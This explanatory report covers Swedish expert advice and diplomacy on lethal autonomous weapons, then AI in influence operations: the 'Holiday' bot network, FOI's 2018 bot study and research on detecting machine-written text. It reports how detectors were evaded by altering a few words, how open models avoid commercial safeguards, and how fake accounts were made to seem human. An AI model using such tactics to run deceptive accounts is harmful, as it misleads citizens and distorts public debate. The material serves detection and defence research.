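Expert advice on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) has reached the foreign ministry largely through its delegation on international law and disarmament (Folkrätts- och nedrustningsdelegationen), chaired by the foreign minister or a stand-in. The first working group, under Ola Engdahl, then at the Swedish Defence University, reported in 2016. Its members agreed that LAWS did not yet exist but disagreed on how to treat them. The next report said the group had concluded that there were grounds to think existing law already regulated LAWS well, but Engdahl's own summary, in the 2021 report, lists this only as one side of the argument.

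Christer Ahlström, director of the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, led the second group from October 2019. Hagström, Appelgren and Beran took part for FOI, alongside officials, officers, researchers and civil society representatives. The delegation had asked how Sweden could best pursue "an effective ban" on LAWS that are incompatible with international law. Ahlström replied that existing law was essentially sufficient. He argued that the leading military powers opposed new rules, civilian industry drove the technology, and inspectors could hardly verify what an algorithm does. He also thought the Swedish military would probably benefit more from better application of existing law than from a general ban.

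Ahlström proposed that the CCW adopt by consensus a document clarifying what sufficient human control means. He also suggested a preventive ban on using fully autonomous weapons against people if the weapons could not tell civilians from combatants. The members could not agree on the report, so Ahlström submitted it in his own name in May 2020. The report is therefore not evidence of the three FOI researchers' views or of FOI's position.

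Eva Walder, a former disarmament ambassador, led the follow-up group, and Hagström was its only member from FOI. All eleven members endorsed the April 2021 report. They recommended a stepwise approach within the CCW, starting with a political declaration and a code of conduct, followed by a binding protocol that would either ban or regulate LAWS. They advised Sweden to look elsewhere only if the CCW was clearly no longer an option.

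Some members, however, thought a ban could be effective only if it included the states able to build the weapons. Others argued that treaties had influenced states outside them, or that major powers might join later. The group also disagreed on whether existing law was enough. The Armed Forces' representative considered a general ban neither effective nor appropriate, but accepted rules based on meaningful human control, reasoning that a weapon without it had no military justification. The Swedish section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which had a seat in the group, had called on Sweden to lead the push for a ban and questioned why it was moving so slowly.

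Swedish politicians chose the goal of a ban, and these experts mainly influenced how Sweden pursued it. In 2018 Swedish diplomats still called a binding instrument premature. In 2019 the ministers Isabella Lövin and Ann Linde publicly argued for an effective ban, and on 12 February 2020 Linde, as foreign minister, announced that Sweden would push for one. Ahlström reported three months later. The official wording helped reconcile the politicians' goal with the experts' approach, because a ban on weapons "incompatible with international law" can mean a major new treaty or little more than existing law.

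FOI's role continued outside the groups. By 2021 the foreign ministry had funded work on the subject at both FOI and the peace research institute SIPRI.

### The Geneva talks in 2025 and 2026

By September 2025 Sweden was ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. It was one of 39 CCW parties named in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which three observer states also supported. The Dutch chair of the GGE, the group of governmental experts that prepares the talks, had drafted a "rolling text" of elements for a possible agreement, and the signatories called it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Sweden also joined a working paper that November that took the same position. This was a clear change from its 2018 position, although supporting negotiations on "an instrument" does not commit Sweden to a complete ban.

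There is less evidence of Sweden's position in 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists Sweden among the countries that spoke at least five times at the March session, but does not report what its delegates said. By September, 76 states had at some point supported negotiating on the text, 70 of them parties to the convention. Sweden is counted because of its 2025 statement.

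The newer drafting only partly answers Musco Eklund's objection. The central phrase became "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which implies that the right amount of control varies. Delegates were still debating what it meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), so by her standard the concept still seemed too loose for a treaty. But a text doesn't have to be ready to sign before negotiations can start, and most of the convention's parties now think this one is a good enough basis for them. Negotiations could also produce an agreed definition, so requiring one first would delay it.

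The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that the experts finished their work in early September 2026, when 128 countries reached consensus on a document that could lead to global rules. Before the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Sweden was not among the seven. During the week of the conference, the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control.

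The proposal failed, and on 21 November the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing anyone to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker wording. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can also block an agreement in 2028. Walder's group advised Sweden to leave the CCW only when that route was clearly closed. Two more years of talks keep it formally open, and Sweden will have to judge how long the majority should wait without a mandate to negotiate.

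## AI in information influence operations

An information influence operation is a coordinated and deceptive attempt, often by a foreign state, to sway opinion or decisions in a society. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar) is responsible for identifying and countering such operations, and it trains other authorities to recognise them. FOI does research, including on whether software can distinguish fake accounts and machine-written text from genuine ones. The Psychological Defence Agency also gets research from elsewhere, including its 2024 report on how attackers can exploit weaknesses in language models, *Foreign Information Manipulation & Interference* by Bjurling, Thore and Riad, which came from the research institute RISE.

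### What AI changes, step by step

Influence operations are much older than language models, and their steps have largely stayed the same. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, describes software that carries out all of them. It finds a receptive audience, invents characters for the accounts, writes their posts, spreads the posts, and measures the response to adjust the next round.

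A recent Swedish case illustrates most of these steps. In August 2026 the Psychological Defence Agency (2026) described a network it calls "Holiday", made up of about 1,200 accounts on X and partly driven by AI. The agency assessed that a state had bought the network from a company in East Asia, but it made no definitive technical attribution.

Influence operations used to target broad demographic groups. Software can now sort people by mood or by distrust of institutions, based on what they post. Holiday used a simpler method, in which its accounts posted about whatever Swedish users were discussing most, some strongly for a proposal and others strongly against it.

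Producing text in a small language once required staff who wrote it well. Fredheim and Pamment (2025) point out in *Assessing the risks and opportunities posed by AI-enhanced influence operations* that multilingual models make it easier for foreigners to pose as locals. An operator who runs an open model privately also avoids the safeguards of the large commercial services. By 2026, Holiday's posts included sarcasm and humour, and its profile pictures were AI-generated.

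The accounts also have to be believable. Those in the Swedish part of Holiday were all more than ten years old, but in spring 2025 they changed usernames and deleted traces of earlier activity. Falsified location data placed them in Sweden. Between political posts they wrote about football and longing for the holidays, probably to seem human. After a pause in late 2025, the network came back larger and posted around the clock.

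The accounts spread their material by using hashtags, replying to large Swedish accounts and joining pile-ons against politicians, authorities and companies. Real users began to answer them. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, had found the first accounts after an exercise led by the Psychological Defence Agency. That agency and the telecoms regulator PTS alerted X, which closed the whole network in summer 2026.

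FOI's best-known research on AI in information influence operations focuses more on the accounts and text that attackers use than on how they choose an audience.

### Automated accounts in the 2018 election

Johan Fernquist led FOI's study of automated Twitter accounts around the Swedish election of 9 September 2018, according to Bloomberg (2018). FOI released a first report before the vote. Fernquist, his FOI colleague Lisa Kaati and the digital media researcher Ralph Schroeder then extended the analysis to the end of September. They used a few election hashtags and keywords to collect 1,005,276 tweets by 70,973 accounts.

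The researchers sorted the accounts with a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. It used 140 features, such as the ratio of followers to accounts followed and the time between retweets, and learned from accounts that other researchers had labelled as bot or human. A "bot" in this study is any account that behaves in an automated way, even if a person runs it.

The program classified about 6 percent of the accounts as bots, and these had written 8 percent of the tweets. If all the accounts that Twitter had suspended were also bots, the share would be 12 percent of accounts. From July to August, the number of active bots rose by 167 percent and the number of genuine accounts by 118 percent, so there were only about 22 percent more bots per genuine account.

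FOI's first report also found that bots were 40 percent more likely than genuine accounts to express support for the Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party. The Associated Press article *Swedish study notes surge in automated Twitter accounts* (Olsen, 2018) misreported this, saying that 40 percent of the bots were more likely to support the party. FOI's figure compares the rates of support in the two groups, so if 20 percent of genuine accounts had supported the party, for example, 28 percent of bots would have.

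The study provides much stronger evidence that automated accounts were present than that they influenced anyone. Most of the bots were outside the main network of accounts that retweeted one another. Nine of the ten most retweeted accounts were genuine, and Twitter had suspended the tenth. Schroeder (2020) nevertheless argued in *Even in Sweden?* that misinformation and alternative news sites would require continued vigilance. FOI did not analyse who was behind the bots.

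It is unknown how often the program mistook people for bots. The researchers tested it on 991 spam bots from a mayoral election in Rome and 991 genuine accounts, and it did better than comparable methods. They acknowledged that the result might overstate the program's performance, because the same author had produced the test data and some of the training data. The test also did not measure the error rate for Swedes arguing about politics.

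*Fantastic bots and where to find them* (Svenaeus, 2020), an Uppsala master's thesis prompted by FOI's study, suggests that gap matters a great deal. Svenaeus ran five detection methods on Swedish political accounts. In one set of nearly 1,000 accounts, the methods flagged between 0.3 and 51 percent as bots. In another set of about 240 accounts, all confirmed by hand as human, they wrongly flagged between 0.8 and 44 percent. The model with the highest false alarm rate had scored 96 percent accuracy on its own test data. Svenaeus's models used fewer features than FOI's, so these are not FOI's error rates. The thesis found only minor evidence that earlier research was flawed.

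In *Extracting Account Attributes for Analyzing Influence on Twitter* (2019), FOI researchers Fernquist, Svenonius and colleagues objected that bot detectors rarely show why they flag an account, and that outsiders can estimate their false alarms only on artificial training data. They proposed describing each account by nine attributes instead, which lets an analyst see why an account looks suspicious and disagree. One attribute measures how unevenly the account's posts fall across the minutes of the hour and the seconds of the minute, since few people post at exactly the same minute of every hour. Another is the number of different users the account has retweeted divided by its total number of retweets. A value near zero suggests that the account exists to promote somebody.

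Holiday would have escaped some of the older detection rules. One method that Svenaeus tested flags any account that posts at least 450 times in a week. Holiday produced a little over 50,000 posts, comments and shares in total, so at most about 110 of its 1,200 accounts could have reached that threshold.

### Detecting machine-written text

Harald Stiff and Fredrik Johansson, both then at FOI, compared four detectors of machine-written text in *Detecting computer-generated disinformation* (2021). The Swedish Armed Forces and the EU funded the work. Three of the detectors were ready-made, and the fourth was OpenAI's large detector with further training on news articles, tweets and Reddit comments. Most of the machine-written text came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and Grover, a model built to write news. Humans wrote half of each test set, so random guessing would be right 50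 percent of the time.

| Type of text | OpenAI's large detector | Same detector, further trained |
|---|---|---|
| News articles (larger Grover model) | 90.9% | 95.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| Tweets | 66.6% | 82.2% |
| Reddit comments | 69.3% | 70.0% |
| Tweets collected from actual bot accounts | 77.6% | 67.8% |

Length explains much of the pattern. The news articles averaged more than 570 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the tweets only 21, which gives a detector little text to analyse. The last row is more worrying. Further training improved detection of tweets like those in the training data but worsened it for tweets from other generators, so the detector had probably learned patterns specific to particular models. When the researchers steered the generated tweets towards a negative tone, as a propagandist might, the further-trained detector's accuracy fell from 82 to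 67 percent.

The detectors were easy to evade. When an attack program misspelled or otherwise altered about 4 percent of the words in machine-written Yelp reviews, the large detector's accuracy on them dropped from 87 to 7 percent. The altered reviews also fooled detectors that the program had not targeted, though to a lesser extent. Brynielsson demonstrated the same weakness with images.

Stiff and Johansson found one promising remedy, which was to give the further-trained detector ten tweets at a time. This raised its accuracy from 82.2 to 98.9 percent, but it works only if an account doesn't mix human- and machine-written posts. They tested only English, so the results are little evidence of how well it works in Swedish.

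These figures are now out of date. The paper also tested detectors on samples from GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and the best one classified 81.5 percent of them correctly, although the texts were nearly as long as the news articles. Models have improved greatly since, and an attacker can switch to a new one faster than a defender can collect examples and retrain a detector. Fredheim and Pamment still see some promise in searching large collections of posts for statistical anomalies or signs of a common prompt, which no single post would reveal.

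### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when machine-written posts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts about an election are machine-written, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the human posts. It would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so only about 16 percent of its 590 flags would be correct.

Somebody who simply counted the flags would report that 5.9 percent of the posts were automated, almost six times the true share. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this:

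true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1 percent. But the result is sensitive to the assumed false alarm rate. If the analyst assumed 4 percent instead of 5, the estimate would double to about 2 percent. The example shows that a figure like FOI's 6 percent in 2018 is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate measured on Swedish accounts. The similarity between 5.9 and 6 percent is a coincidence and doesn't show that the bots in FOI's figure were really people.

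Stiff and Johansson's real detector did worse on tweets than the imaginary one. Their results imply that, after further training, it caught 78 percent of machine-written tweets and wrongly flagged about 14 percent of human ones. It would flag about 1,420 of the same 10,000 posts, and only one in eighteen of those flags would be correct. If it judged ten tweets at a time, nearly half of the accounts it flagged would be machine-run, assuming 100 machine-run accounts among 10,000 and an even spread of the remaining errors.

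Anyone monitoring an election should therefore use a detector to decide what to examine, and should not remove accounts or announce a foreign campaign on its output alone, because a false alarm may involve a citizen taking part in the debate. Further checks can look for coordination, such as many accounts with similar names, pictures or phrases posting at the same moment, but these take time, which is scarce before a vote. *Double Check* (Haag, 2022) reports that during the 2022 election campaign, some people suggested there was evidence of foreign troll farms and bots before the data had been fully published or verified. Careless accusations can also do damage, since suspicion of genuine material erodes trust too, as the Psychological Defence Agency warns in *AI and malign information influence*.

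### More volume, uncertain effect

FOI's more recent open work on the subject includes *AI-genererat innehåll och desinformation på sociala medier* (Voytiv and Svahn, 2026), a literature review commissioned by the Swedish media authority, Mediemyndigheten. Voytiv and Svahn searched for research published between June 2022 and June 2025 and got 2,316 hits, including duplicates. Technical experiments dominated the research, most often on Twitter/X. Several studies showed that users are poor at recognising synthetic content. There was much less research on TikTok, Nordic countries, children, and whether detection works outside the laboratory.

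In *Vad säger forskningen om AI och desinformation på sociala medier?*, the media authority's analysts Karlsson, Strandell and Swanström concluded from the review that it was hard to identify clear, empirically based consequences of AI-generated content, although such content plainly strengthened several risks. Others are more alarmed. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, calls the combination of AI agents and language models a new frontier in information warfare. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia conclude from a seven-day health campaign that such systems can achieve measurable changes in behaviour within days. The campaign is weak evidence of effect because they do not make clear whether it ran among real users or in a simulation.

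The two sides disagree less about volume. AI lets a small group run more accounts, in more languages, at lower cost. Holiday's posts received more views, likes and replies after its 2026 upgrade, which is evidence of reach, but the Psychological Defence Agency did not measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

Most of the research in FOI's review wasn't designed to measure the effect, so the shortage of evidence doesn't mean that the effect is small. An election result would also be a poor test of a network like Holiday. Its accounts argued both for and against the government, so it could have made the debate angrier without moving votes towards any party. A better test would compare people who had encountered the accounts with similar people who had not, ideally with measurements of their opinions from before the campaign.
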